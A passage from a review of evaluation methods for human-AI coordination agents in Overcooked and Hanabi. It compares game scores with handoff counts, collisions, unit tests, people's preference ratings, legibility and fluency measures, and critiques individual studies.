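The researchers counted constructive interdependences, which in these kitchens are mostly handoffs of onions and dishes. They also counted attempted handoffs, which are actions that could start a handoff, such as placing an onion on the counter, and how many of these attempts the agent did not respond to.

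The clearest result comes from self-play in Counter Circuit. Since a soup is worth 20 points, the last column follows from the other two.

| Agent with a copy of itself | Score | Constructive interdependences | Per soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 120 | 10.23 | 1.7 |
| HSP | 120 | 1.82 | 0.3 |
| MEP | 100 | 1.05 | 0.2 |
| FCP | 60 | 0 | 0 |

COLE and HSP both served six soups, but the COLE cooks exchanged more than five times as many useful objects. The score does not show this difference. With the human model, MEP scored higher than COLE (140 compared with 100) despite less exchange (1.05 constructive interdependences compared with 7.52).

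The results with people were as follows:

| Agent with people | Counter Circuit: score | Constructive | Attempts unanswered | Forced Coordination: score | Constructive | Attempts unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.89 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.37 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.92 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.69 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.38 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.05 | 41% |
| FCP | 22.6 | 0.97 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.06 | 37% |

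In Counter Circuit, the agents left between 70% and 98% of people's attempts to cooperate unanswered. The correlation between score and constructive interdependence was 0.81 where cooperation was required and 0.19 where it was optional, which means the two measures shared about 66% of their variation in the first case and 4% in the second (the squares of the correlations). Biswas and colleagues conclude that the score is a reliable stand-in for cooperation only when the task requires cooperation.

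### Why the high correlation is partly built in

Every soup in Forced Coordination needs three onions and a dish from the other side, which makes four handoffs. Dividing the average scores with people by 20 gives the number of soups, and multiplying that by four gives 11.4 for COLE, 8.8 for MEP, 12.1 for HSP and 7.1 for FCP. The reported counts of constructive interdependence are 11.37, 8.69, 12.05 and 7.06. The average count in this kitchen was therefore about four times the number of soups, which was almost inevitable because a handoff counts only if the team serves the soup. The correlation of 0.81 presumably comes from individual rounds, which vary more than the averages.

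So the required kitchen doesn't provide independent evidence that good scores come from good cooperation. It provides two measurements of almost the same thing.

The low correlation in Counter Circuit may have a statistical explanation too. Teams averaged fewer than two constructive interdependences per round with every agent, which means many rounds must have had few or none. When the counts cover such a narrow range, chance differences between rounds can easily weaken a correlation. People and agents did earn points there with few handoffs, but hardly any teams passed onions regularly, so we can't tell how doing that would affect the score.

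### Is a team with few handoffs cooperating badly?

A low count can also result from a sensible division of work. Counter Circuit has two pots. If each cook fills one, fetches its own onions and keeps out of the other's way, the pair may never exchange an object. Both cooks contribute, and each may be adjusting its route to suit the other, but their constructive interdependence is zero. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge other forms of interdependence, including the pooled kind, in which members work separately and combine their results, but their measure doesn't include it.

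The search-and-rescue example suggests that the method could cover more than handoffs. A firefighter who puts out a fire lets a nurse treat a victim in 20 steps instead of 100. This counts as interdependence because the researchers list "fire extinguished" as a fact. In a kitchen, they could list "corridor clear" as a fact and give a cook credit for stepping aside. But in the Overcooked results, a cook gets no credit for making room, waiting at the right moment or leaving the nearer pot to its partner.

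The unanswered attempts are better evidence of unresponsive agents than the low counts, because in each one somebody put an object within reach and the agent didn't use it. But an "attempt" doesn't always mean that the person wanted help. Someone may put an onion down just to free a hand for a dish, and many participants were new to the game and may have put things on counters by mistake.

In Forced Coordination, the team can't score without handoffs, yet agents still left 37% to 41% of attempts unanswered. Some of those attempts were probably surplus onions, or objects that nobody had time to use. If a similar share of attempts in Counter Circuit was accidental or came too late, the remaining gap is still about 30 percentage points for COLE and 60 for FCP. This correction is approximate because the kitchens differ in other ways, but it suggests that the agents did ignore many offers.

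FCP's results also show why the direction of a handoff matters. The FCP agent ignored 98% of what people offered, yet its teams averaged 0.97 constructive interdependences. In most of these, the person probably picked up something the agent had put down. In those cases the person adapted to the agent, but the count would be the same if the agent had adapted to the person.

### A partner who doesn't compensate

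When the scripted cook kept putting onions on the counter, COLE scored 36 and MEP 43.33. HSP and FCP ignored every onion it offered and scored zero. Here the score did reveal a problem, because the scripted cook stuck to its plan instead of making the soup itself. When paired with people in the same kitchen, HSP averaged 41.1 and FCP 22.6.

We would expect this difference if people compensated for unresponsive agents. It doesn't prove that they did, since people also move differently from the script and may have blocked the agents less. An easy test would be to pair the agent with a partner that does only its own half of the job.

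COLE's and MEP's scores with the scripted cook came mainly from the agents' own work. COLE's 36 points amount to 1.8 soups, which contain 5.4 onions, and the team averaged only 0.60 constructive interdependences. Biswas and colleagues compare that 0.60 with 4.425, their benchmark for a team in which both cooks follow the cooperative plan. The benchmark is 6.59 for MEP and zero for HSP and FCP. It shouldn't vary by agent if both cooks follow the same plan, so the researchers may have scaled it to the number of soups each team served.

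Several other figures in the study are questionable. MEP's constructive interdependence with the scripted cook is 0.83 in the table but 1.83 in the text, and the published version has the same discrepancy. MEP also has the same two counts, 1.05 and 29.5, whether it plays with a copy of itself or with the human model, although its scores differ. In Forced Coordination, COLE scores 200 points in self-play, which corresponds to ten soups and therefore at least 40 handoffs, but the table gives 30.43. These problems do not affect the contrast between COLE and HSP in Counter Circuit, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences.

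The scores with people may also not have been high. Carroll and colleagues' estimate for a person playing Counter Circuit alone works out to 60 points per 400 steps. If a 60-second round had about that many steps, only the teams with COLE averaged more than a competent person working alone. The other three averages would then look poor even without any information about handoffs. However, the study's participants were mostly beginners, so they may have scored less than 60 on their own.

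Finally, the study uses only one kitchen of each type. Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination differ in whether they require cooperation, but also in their routes and in how easily the cooks get in each other's way. A more reliable comparison would use several kitchens of each type, or change a single kitchen by closing a gap in the counter.

### Who served the soup

A simpler measure is each member's share of the work. McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, used it in a small demonstration of their software for online experiments. They trained an agent by self-play in Cramped Room, and people recruited online each played 20 games with it. They kept the data of 23 of the 29 participants, excluding those who had been inactive at least 97.5% of the time or had left the web page for most of a game.

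The human-agent teams' scores stayed about the same over the 20 games, but the people delivered a growing share of the soups. Pairs of people, in contrast, improved steadily. McDonald and Gonzalez attribute the flat scores to the agent's ability to do most of the task alone. The people probably kept learning, but the agent had already been doing the work they learned to do, so the score hid both their early difficulties and their progress.

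Another possible explanation is that people changed jobs without doing more work, leaving the onions to the agent and carrying the soups themselves. McDonald and Gonzalez observed a preference for delivering over filling the pot. We can't tell from the number of deliveries alone whether total useful work changed.

The two kitchens with 60 points show the same limit. A serves all three soups in both, so its share of deliveries is 100% whether B stands in a corner or fetches every onion. Biswas and colleagues list studies with broader counts, such as Bishop and colleagues' "productive chef actions", which would include B's work with the onions. But even a full count of useful actions doesn't show whether either cook responded to the other. Two cooks who each make half the soup may be coordinating closely or ignoring each other.

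### Collisions and idle time

Cooks can also get in each other's way. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, counted the movements that failed because the cooks blocked each other, and divided the total by the number of deliveries. Forty people each played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven agents in each of the five standard kitchens. The researchers' own agent, which had practised with partners trained to avoid particular states, had the fewest collisions per delivery.

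It also had the highest score in every kitchen and the highest average rating for coordination. The same agent was best on all three measures, so the study gives no example of a good score hiding a collision problem. Some of this agreement is again built in, because dividing by deliveries lowers the collision rate of teams that score more. A pair that collides 12 times has four collisions per delivery if it serves three soups and two if it serves six. Reporting collisions per minute as well would separate clumsy movement from slow cooking.

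Collisions can reveal an active agent that obstructs its partner, but not an idle one that stays out of the way. If B stands in a corner for the whole game, the pair will have no collisions.

Idle time, the share of steps on which a cook does nothing, is the obvious measure for that case. Biswas and colleagues note that earlier studies used it, but that such measures depend heavily on the layout and the task. In Forced Coordination, the cook at the pots often has to wait for the next onion. Waiting can also be cooperative, as in the NestRL experiments, where some agents learned to wait until their partner had shown which salad it was making. Idle time also misses wasted movement, such as a cook carrying the same onion back and forth all game.

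The measures complement each other. In the following made-up games, A and B always score 60 points in a kitchen where cooperation is optional:

| Game | Useful handoffs | B's offers that A ignores | Soups A serves | B's idle time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B stands in a corner | 0 | none made | 3 of 3 | nearly all |
| B fetches the onions and A uses them | 9 | none | 3 of 3 | little |
| Each cook uses its own pot | 0 | none made | 2 of 3 | little |
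| B offers onions, but A fetches its own | 0 | all | 3 of 3 | little |

No single column distinguishes all four games from one another. The handoff count is the same in the games with the idle partner, the sensible division of work and the ignored offers. The delivery count distinguishes only the third game from the rest, and idle time distinguishes only the first. Taken together, the four columns show a different pattern for each game.

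### Testing one situation at a time

All these measures describe what happened in ordinary games, so they can miss situations that rarely arise. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) proposed an approach based on unit tests, which programmers write to check one piece of software at a time. They first tried to measure robustness by having agents play with people, but differences between people made the results too noisy to interpret without a huge sample. They then built situations by hand where the right response was obvious, and checked whether the agent produced it within a time limit.

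Their tests fall into three groups:

- State robustness tests put the agent in an unusual situation where the right action is roughly the same with any partner. For example, an onion that the agent needs is lying on a counter, and the agent should pick it up.
- Agent robustness tests depend on what the partner is doing. If the partner insists on delivering a soup and the agent is in the way, the agent should move.
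- Agent robustness tests with memory require the agent to work out from earlier steps what kind of partner it has. If the partner has stopped moving or is acting at random, the agent should take over its tasks.

Knott and colleagues varied the starting positions and the objects on the counters in each situation, because small changes can alter what a trained agent does. They wrote the final set of tests for four new kitchens.

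None of the agents that Knott and colleagues trained with deep reinforcement learning passed more than 65% of the tests. A planning program with hand-written rules passed 86% of the state tests, 95% of the agent tests and 75% of the memory tests. The researchers take these high scores as a sign that the tests measure reasonable behaviour. But the program had almost no memory, so its 75% also suggests that an agent can pass many of the memory tests without remembering what its partner did.

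Test results and average reward sometimes moved in opposite directions. When the researchers started training games from a wider variety of situations, the agents passed more tests but earned a lower average reward in validation games. Anyone choosing agents by average reward would have rejected this change, even though it made the agents more robust.

The onion test is close to the situation in which Biswas and colleagues' agents performed worst. An agent that ignores its partner's offer fails the test, whatever the team would have scored. The test with a motionless partner instead rewards the agent for compensating. A good agent should take over when its partner stops, as a good human partner would, but doing so makes the team's score less informative about the partner that stopped.

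Unit tests can't replace ordinary games. Knott and colleagues stress that even a perfect result wouldn't prove an agent robust, since the tests cover only situations that somebody thought of. The researchers also discarded situations where the right response was unclear, and those may include some of the most interesting choices in teamwork, such as whether to keep waiting for a slow partner or start doing its job.

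### What to report beside the score

The easiest addition is a baseline with an idle agent. If a person earns 60 points while the agent stands idle and 65 with the trained agent, the trained agent has added only 5 points. This calculation uses the difference reward for evaluation instead of training. The result can be negative if the agent gets in the way. Researchers would need to test the same people in both conditions, because solo ability varies, and change the order of the games so that practice doesn't favour one condition.

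An evaluation should also state which kitchens require cooperation and report their results separately from those where it is optional. In a single average, good scores in the optional kitchens can hide an agent's failures in kitchens where its partner can't take over its work. At least one test partner should do only its own part of the job, as the scripted cook did.

The total number of handoffs is less useful than the number per soup, split by who gave and who received, along with the share of offers each side accepted. Deliveries should be counted together with other tasks, including fetching onions, filling pots and bringing dishes. Collisions and idle time help explain why an agent contributed little, since it may have been blocked, waiting or inactive. Researchers should report the spread of these figures as well as the average, because an agent that accepts half of all offers may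 accept half of each partner's offers, or every offer from half of its partners and none from the rest.

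## How well the score predicts people's ratings of a partner

Researchers can tell from a record of play that an agent ignored its partner's offers, but not whether the partner minded. To find out, they have to ask people what they thought of the agent and compare the answers with the scores.

### Two Hanabi agents with similar scores

Siu and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 29 adults and two Hanabi agents: Other-Play, a learned agent designed for unfamiliar partners, and SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules. The researchers expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it.

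After a practice game, each person played three games with one agent and three with the other, without knowing which was which. The researchers varied which agent came first because people improve with practice, and scores did rise from the first set of games to the second. Participants rated the agent after every game and compared the two agents directly at the end.

Scores did not differ significantly between SmartBot and Other-Play (p = 0.709). But on seven of the eight comparison questions, people significantly favoured SmartBot. They preferred playing with it, trusted it more, understood it better and felt that it understood them better. They also thought it was more reliable, played better and had a better grasp of the game. Opinion was split on the eighth question, about mental workload. Some people found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up on working with it. "I gave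 him information and he just throws it away," one participant complained.

Most of the sample were experienced players, with 19 of the 29 rating their experience of Hanabi at 6 or 7 on a scale from 1 to 7. These players rated Other-Play much lower for teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding than the other ten did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. A sample with more beginners might have shown a weaker preference for SmartBot.

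The p-value also doesn't show that the agents performed equally well. A difference as large as the observed one would be common if they did, but also if there were a small real difference. The published figures give a rough idea of how large a difference the study could have missed. Ten people had three-game totals that differed by at least 17 points between the agents, and for five of them the gap was at least 28, with a maximum of 57. Even if the other 19 people had scored exactly the same with both agents, the differences would have a standard deviation of about 5.5 points per game. With 29 people, the 95% confidence interval would extend about two points either side of the average difference. To claim equal performance, the researchers would have had to decide in advance how small a difference would be negligible, and then show that the whole interval lay within that limit.

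Some individual results are harder to explain by a hidden difference in score. Three people scored 24 out of 25 in a game with Other-Play, yet all three gave the most extreme answer possible in favour of SmartBot. Their three-game totals with Other-Play and SmartBot were 57 and 28, 68 and 48, and 70 and 35. This small group was selected for its high scores, but it shows that a person can score twice as much with one agent and still strongly prefer the other.

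### Eight agents and 241 people

Other-Play and SmartBot differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference people cared about. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested eight agents with 241 people. The agents were Other-Play, SmartBot, a second rule-based program called HolmesBot, a learned agent called Any-Play, three versions of a learned agent called Off-Belief Learning, and RandomBot, which picks legal moves at random. Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, and the first game of each set was practice. Participants received $5 plus $1 for every point of their average score, so they had a reason to score well.

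After each set, participants rated their agreement with eight statements. Two were about how well they and the bot were playing. The other six said that the team worked well together, the participant understood the bot's intentions, the bot understood the participant's intentions, the participant trusted the bot, the bot was predictable, and the team would do well in a future game. The teamwork rating is the sum of these six answers, which the researchers say runs from 0 to 35 (six seven-point answers would normally span 36 points). Because the last statement is about performance, some correlation between the rating and the score is built in.

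The researchers also had the agents play each other for 125 games per pairing and calculated ten measures of each agent's play from those games. The table shows each measure's correlation with the teamwork rating. An asterisk marks correlations that were not statistically significant.

| Measure | With RandomBot | Without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the person and agent together | 0.35 | 0.20 |
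| Self-play score | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Cross-play score, same training method | not calculated | 0.23 |
| Cross-play score, other kinds of agent | 0.37 | 0.05* |
| Action diversity | −0.09* | 0.30 |
| Diversity of action-response pairs | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Instantaneous coordination | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Context independence | −0.03* | −0.22 |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| Playing a card known to be unplayable | 0.33 | 0.06* |
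| Playing a card known to be playable | 0.42 | 0.17 |

A correlation of 0.35 means the score accounts for about 12% of the variation in ratings, and 0.20 means about 4%. Much of the stronger correlation comes from RandomBot, which loses almost every game quickly and received the lowest ratings. Without RandomBot, a team that scored ten points more than another rated its agent only about two points higher on average.

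Cross-play with other kinds of agent, a common substitute for tests with people, predicted people's ratings even less well. Other-Play and Any-Play had the highest average cross-play scores, at 16.4 and 16.1 points, but people gave both low ratings and scored fewer points with them than with the Off-Belief Learning agents.

### Varied and coordinated actions

Action diversity measures how evenly an agent uses its possible moves. A Hanabi player with five cards has 20 kinds of action: playing or discarding any of the five, and hinting at any of five colours or five ranks. If $p(x)$ is the share of turns on which the agent takes action $x$, its action diversity is the Shannon entropy

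$$H=-\sum_{x}p(x)\log p(x)$$

An agent that discards the same card position on every turn has an entropy of 0, and one that uses all 20 actions equally has an entropy of about 3.0 (with natural logarithms). HolmesBot's entropy of 2.56 is equivalent to using 13 actions equally often, and one Off-Belief Learning agent's 2.82 is equivalent to using about 17.

Among the seven agents that don't play at random, those with more varied actions received higher ratings. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may prefer a partner with a wider range of moves. But RandomBot has the highest action diversity, at 2.91, so including it removes the correlation. People probably like varied play only when it suits the situation. Siu and colleagues add that in other tasks, such as production-line work, people might want a partner that does the same thing every time.

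The second diversity measure applies the same formula to the 400 possible pairs of one player's action and the other's response. RandomBot scores low on this measure because its games end so early that its partners mostly give opening hints.

Instantaneous coordination measures how much one player's action reveals about the other's next one. Its formula is the mutual information

$$I(a^A_t;a^B_{t+1})=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

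where $p(x,y)$ is how often action $x$ by player A precedes action $y$ by player B. If B's moves have nothing to do with A's, the sum is zero. RandomBot's value was 0.02, the Off-Belief Learning agents ranged from 0.16 to 0.33, and Any-Play and HolmesBot had the highest values, at 0.44 and 0.45.

The researchers expected ratings to be highest at intermediate levels of instantaneous coordination, because an agent that only reacts to the last move may neglect plans that take several turns. They therefore fitted a parabola for this measure and a straight line for every other. A straight line is a special case of a parabola, so a parabola always fits the same data at least as well. This means the 0.52 for instantaneous coordination is not directly comparable with the 0.35 for the score.

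Context independence is high when an agent uses each action for one purpose, regardless of the situation. Hanabi has far more situations than actions, so a good player has to make the same hint mean different things at different times. Agents with lower context independence tended to get higher ratings.

### Moves that look plainly wrong

The last three measures in the table come from game theory. A move is dominated if another available move gives a better result whatever the other player does. For example, if the red stack has reached 2 and a player knows from hints that one of its cards is the red 3, playing the card scores a point immediately, while discarding it scores nothing and loses a useful card. Over a whole game, discarding might occasionally be better, since it recovers a hint token and the deck has a second red 3. Siu and colleagues judge moves by the current turn only, because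 people can't look many turns ahead and are likely to react to what seems wrong now.

Without RandomBot, the fitted line drops by 9 points, about a quarter of the rating scale, for each percentage point of turns on which an agent discards a card it knows to be playable. None of the other seven agents did so on more than 0.5% of turns, so the line drops by only about 4.5 points within the range of the data, and anything beyond that is extrapolation. RandomBot discarded known playable cards on 4.1% of turns. At that rate, the line would predict a rating 37 points below that of an agent that never did so, which is more than the whole scale. With RandomBot included in the fit, the drop is about 2.5 points per percentage point.

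These frequencies come from games between agents, so they don't show how often the participants saw such a discard. The participants' own objections are more direct evidence. They could click a button labelled "Partner's Last Move was Questionable" at any time. Of the clicks that followed an agent's discard, 13% were for discarding a card it knew to be playable. Of those that followed a card the agent played, 43% were for a card it knew to be unplayable. The researchers point out that both moves were rare when agents played each other. Counting these moves in the games with people would give a closer comparison, because an agent that gets unfamiliar hints may behave differently. The clicks show that people noticed both moves and objected to them, though most of the discards they objected to were of cards the agent didn't know to be playable.

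Avoiding moves that look wasteful to a partner could lower the team's score, because an agent that plans further ahead than its partner may see that such a move is excellent. Siu and colleagues suggest training agents not to make such moves or having them explain their reasons beforehand, since the partner may lose trust before the benefit appears.

### Learned agents that people rated highly

All three Off-Belief Learning agents were among the highest-rated, and Siu and colleagues conclude that people can prefer a learned partner to a rule-based one. This contradicts the conclusion one might draw from the 29-person study alone, that people simply dislike learned agents.

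Off-Belief Learning starts with a first-level agent that relies only on what the cards and hints establish as fact, without reading a hidden meaning into its partner's choices. A second-level agent then learns to play as if its partner were a first-level agent, and so on up to level four. People played with agents from levels one, two and four. Because the first level has no conventions, each later level builds on behaviour that a newcomer can work out from the rules. This may explain the high ratings, although the study doesn't isolate the cause.

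The larger study's researchers describe the teamwork ratings of Other-Play and SmartBot as comparable and say that this supports their earlier finding, but in 2021 people clearly preferred SmartBot. The participants' inexperience may explain the difference. Only 93 of the 241 rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or higher on a seven-point scale, and many had never played. In 2021, the less experienced players had also rated the two agents about equally. SmartBot follows conventions common among human players, which would help it most with partners who know them.

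### What eight agents can show

Each of the 241 participants rated two agents, giving about 480 ratings. These provide a lot of evidence about how people felt about the eight agents, but much less about why. An agent's action diversity is the same for everyone who played with it, so a correlation between diversity and rating uses only eight different diversity values, or seven without RandomBot. Recruiting more participants would make the average ratings more precise, but it wouldn't add more agents to the comparison.

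The seven agents are also not independent of each other, because three of them come from Off-Belief Learning. Those three have the highest action diversity, the most diverse action-response pairs and the lowest context independence. If people like Off-Belief Learning agents for some other reason, all three measures will still correlate with the ratings. Even a measure that ranked the seven agents at random would place those three together at one end about 6% of the time (2 of 35 possible groupings). With ten unrelated measures, the chance that at least one does so is about 45%.

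Siu and colleagues acknowledge that many of the measures rise and fall together. Fitting them all at once gave unstable results, so they tested each measure separately, with a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of tests. This threshold does not account for the small number of agents. For example, playing a card known to be unplayable has a correlation of 0.33 with people's ratings, which easily passes the significance test and would suggest that people like partners who waste cards. When the researchers left out RandomBot and HolmesBot, the correlation became −0.16. They explain that these two agents lose so early that they seldom hold a card they know to be unplayable.

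The comparison with the score has a different weakness. The calculation uses an agent's average over many games for self-play, but each person's own result for the score with people, which is noisier because it depends on the luck of a few deals. This difference casts doubt on the researchers' surprising conclusion that an agent's average score with other agents predicts ratings better than its average score with people. A better comparison would use each agent's average score with all its human partners. That correlation might be considerably higher, because the Off-Belief Learning agents beat Other-Play and Any-Play on both score and rating.

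Even a reliable correlation would not show that training an agent on one of these measures makes people like it more. Siu and colleagues hope that designers will use their results to write better reward functions, and propose combining the score with the other measures. But these measures are proxies of the kind Laidlaw and colleagues describe, and optimising strongly for them could break their correlation with people's ratings. An agent that earns points for action diversity can get them by playing more like RandomBot. An agent that learns never to discard a playable card may still use hints in a way that nobody understands. To test whether training on a measure improves ratings, researchers would have to train two versions of an agent that differ only in that part of the reward, and have people rate both.

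### Where score and preference agree

In several cooking-game studies, people liked the highest-scoring agent best. This was true of Fictitious Co-Play and of the agent that Kang and colleagues trained with state blocking. The clearest figures come from *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a study with 66 people that used a burrito-making game in which each player sees only a small area around their own character. Its agent, PIP, learns to estimate where an out-of-sight partner is and what the partner will do next. The researchers compared PIP with GAMMA, which trains with partners generated by a learned model, and GOAT, which looks for generated partners that the agent has trouble working with.

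After a tutorial, each person played one two-minute game with each of the three agents, in random order and without knowing which was which. They rated each agent on a seven-point scale and ranked all three at the end.

| | GAMMA | GOAT | PIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 355.7 | 370.4 | 476.0 |
| First choice of | 10 people | 8 people | 48 people |
| Coordination | 3.68 | 3.26 | 5.01 |
| Predictability | 3.33 | 3.11 | 4.83 |
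| Adaptability | 3.29 | 3.11 | 4.89 |
| Overall | 3.45 | 3.18 | 5.27 |

PIP scored 34% more than GAMMA and 29% more than GOAT, and 73% of participants ranked it first. It also had the highest rating in all six questionnaire categories, including two that the table leaves out. The differences between PIP and each of the other agents were statistically significant in score, rank and every category.

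GOAT scored about 4% more than GAMMA, but received lower ratings in all six categories and was the first choice of two fewer people. These differences were not tested for statistical significance. The 15-point gap in score is smaller than the standard error of either average, so the mismatch between score and ratings may be due to chance.

The figures are averages for each agent, so they don't show whether the 48 people who chose PIP had scored more with it than the other 18 had, or whether the score influenced their choice. PIP's predictions of its partner could have both raised the score and made PIP a more pleasant partner.

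*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* reports a similar agreement between score and ratings. Each of 73 people played a short game of Overcooked with six agents, in either the Counter Circuit or the Coordination Ring kitchen. The researchers' own agent, CECP, had trained with varied partners in many computer-generated kitchens, but never in these two. It had the highest average score with people, who also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way than the other agents. A partner that blocks the corridor frustrates people and also reduces the number of soups the team delivers, so some of these ratings would probably agree with the score. The questionnaire asked about enjoyment and coordination but did not ask people to choose a favourite, so we don't know how many would have picked the top scorer.

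Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, studied which role people prefer within a partnership. In their version of chess, one partner names the type of piece to move and the other chooses the move. Each of the 21 players chose a role on every turn. Players mostly kept the role they had, and moves after a switch tended to be worse, perhaps because switching disrupts play or because people switch in difficult positions. Everyone had the same AI partner, playing at the same fixed strength, so the study can't show whether people prefer partners with whom they get better results.

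### Does the size of the score gap matter?

These findings may be consistent if people choose partners by score when the gap is large and by other qualities when it is small. PIP was about 30% ahead, and people chose it. GOAT scored 4% higher than GAMMA, but people didn't rate it higher. SmartBot and Other-Play had no clear difference in score, yet people strongly preferred one over the other. In the larger Hanabi study, the correlation between score and rating was higher with RandomBot included, which would also fit, since no other agent scored nearly as badly.

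But the three people who reached 24 points with Other-Play were exceptions. They chose SmartBot even though their totals with Other-Play were between 42% and 104% higher, a larger gap than PIP's. They may have attributed the difference to lucky cards, or given more weight to what the agent did during the game than to the final total.

The comparison between studies is weak because the games, agents and questions all differed. Agents that score much higher may also be much better in other ways, as PIP was in predictability and adaptability. A person who chooses PIP could be choosing it for its score or for those other qualities.

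None of these studies varied the score gap between two partners while keeping the partners the same. A researcher could do this in Overcooked by making soups cook faster in games with the less responsive of two agents, so that its teams score 10%, 20% or 40% more. At each gap, people would say which partner they would rather keep. The gap at which half of them choose the less responsive agent would show how many points they are willing to give up for a more responsive one.

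## What people want from a partner besides points

### Predictability and legibility

An agent is predictable if its actions match what its partner expects, and legible if its actions make its intentions clear. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa drew this distinction for robot motion in 2013. Predictability depends on $P(a\mid g)$, how likely the partner thinks action $a$ is when it already knows the goal $g$. Legibility depends on $P(g\mid a)$, how sure the partner can be of the goal after seeing the action. Bayes' rule connects the two:

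$$P(g\mid a)=\frac{P(a\mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'}P(a\mid g')\,P(g')}$$

Suppose a cook with an onion has one pot ahead to the left and another equally far ahead to the right. The partner expects a cook going to the left pot to step forward first with probability 0.80, left with 0.18 and right with 0.02. For the right pot, the left and right probabilities are swapped. If both pots are equally likely, a step forward is the most predictable move, but it doesn't help the partner tell which pot the cook wants. A step left is less expected, but it raises the probability that the cook is going to the left pot to $0.18/(0.18+0.02)=90\%$. On an open grid, both routes are the same length, so the cook can be legible without taking extra steps. With counters in the way, the clearer route might be longer.

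In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) had 94 students play Hanabi and then rate how predictable each partner was and how clear that partner's goals were. Each student played two games with another person, two with Piers, a rule-based program modelled on human play, and two with Rainbow, a learned agent that had trained with Piers. On a scale from 1 to 6, Piers averaged 3.7 on both qualities, human partners averaged 3.7 for predictability and 3.8 for clarity, and Rainbow averaged 2.3 on both. A program can therefore seem about as predictable and clear as a person, but the two ratings are so similar that the study can't show which quality matters more.

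Predictability alone is also easy to achieve without being useful. A cook who stands in a corner all game is perfectly predictable.

### Fluency

Two cooks can understand each other's plans and still keep each other waiting. Hoffman (2019), in *Evaluating Fluency in Human–Robot Collaboration*, defines fluency as the "coordinated meshing of joint activities between members of a well-synchronized team". He proposes four objective measures, each as a share of the total task time:

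- Human idle time and robot idle time are two separate measures, one for each partner.
- Concurrent activity is the time both spend working.
- Functional delay is the total time between one partner finishing a step and the other starting the next. It is negative if the next step starts early.

Isaacson, Rice and Boerkoel later suggested adding concurrent idleness, the time when nobody is working. If $I_H$ and $I_R$ are the two idle times and $I_{HR}$ is concurrent idleness, concurrent activity is

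$$C=1-I_H-I_R+I_{HR}$$

If the person is idle 25% of the time and the robot 20%, including 5% when both are idle, their concurrent activity is 60%. In the solo kitchen, where the person does all the cooking, concurrent activity is close to zero, even though the person's almost complete lack of idle time would look fluent on its own.

Only two of the eight statements in Hoffman's questionnaire mention fluency: that the team worked fluently together and that the robot contributed to this. The others concern the robot's intelligence, trustworthiness, cooperativeness, commitment and importance, and whether the human was the most important team member. In the HRI Scale Database's *Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), expert reviewers found that the questionnaire met six of 13 guidelines for developing a scale. They also judged that its statements don't capture fluency as Hoffman defined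 it.

The link between the measures and the questionnaire is uncertain. Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions*, report that viewers' ratings of Hoffman's simulated teams correlated with human idle time and functional delay, but not with the other two measures. They hypothesize that more human idle time means higher perceived fluency, although they summarize the earlier finding as no significant effect. They then showed people videos of a person working with a real robot, with about 50 viewers for each measure. Most answers didn't change with the timing. The clearest exception was that viewers found the team more fluent when both partners were active 49% of the time than when both were active 28% of the time. The answers to this statement were about 18 times more probable if the video made a difference than if it didn't.

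In *Physiological Indicators of Fluency and Engagement during Sequential and Simultaneous Modes* (2023), 24 people sorted materials with a robot themselves, rather than watching someone else do it. They found working at the same time as the robot more fluent and engaging than taking turns, mainly because they had less idle time.

Fluency can also matter more to people than results. Hoffman reports in *Human-Robot Teamwork* that people in a construction task preferred a robot that anticipated what they needed, even though it made errors and the work went no faster. In a kitchen, the equivalent would be an agent that fetches a dish before the soup is ready and sometimes gets in the way.

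### Control over the agent

Instead of having an agent guess what its partner wants, a designer can let the partner decide. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, did this in Overcooked with a method called Behavior Shaping. During training, agent $i$ receives

$$r'_i=R(s,\mathbf a)+\sum_{k=1}^{3}\psi_k(s,\mathbf a\mid\omega_k)$$

The team reward $R$ gives both cooks 1 point for each soup. The bonuses $\psi_k$ go only to the cook who performs the action: $\omega_1$ points for delivering a soup, $\omega_2$ for each onion put in a pot and $\omega_3$ for putting soup in a dish. The training program draws these weights anew for every game from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the agent observes them, so a single policy learns different behaviour for different weights. After training, a weight of 1 means "Encourage", 0 means "Neutral" and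 −1 means "Discourage", and changing a weight changes what the agent observes without further training.

These bonuses are large enough to compete with the team reward. With a weight of 1, the agent gets 3 points for the three onions in a soup, three times the team reward for delivering it. With a delivery weight of −1, the agent gets nothing overall for delivering a soup itself, but still gets 1 point when its partner delivers one. It may therefore leave deliveries to its partner, even if this slows the team down.

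McDonald and Gonzalez first tested whether the method produces good partners when people can't see the controls. Twice in each of the five standard kitchens, 59 people played 45-second rounds to compare a Behavior Shaping agent, with all weights at 0, with an agent trained by self-play. In four kitchens, teams with the Behavior Shaping agent scored significantly higher and most people preferred it. The exception was Forced Coordination, where one cook does everything that the bonuses reward, so the weights create no variety in the other cook's behaviour. Since score and preference favoured the same agent in the same kitchens, this experiment can't show whether people preferred it for its score or for other reasons.

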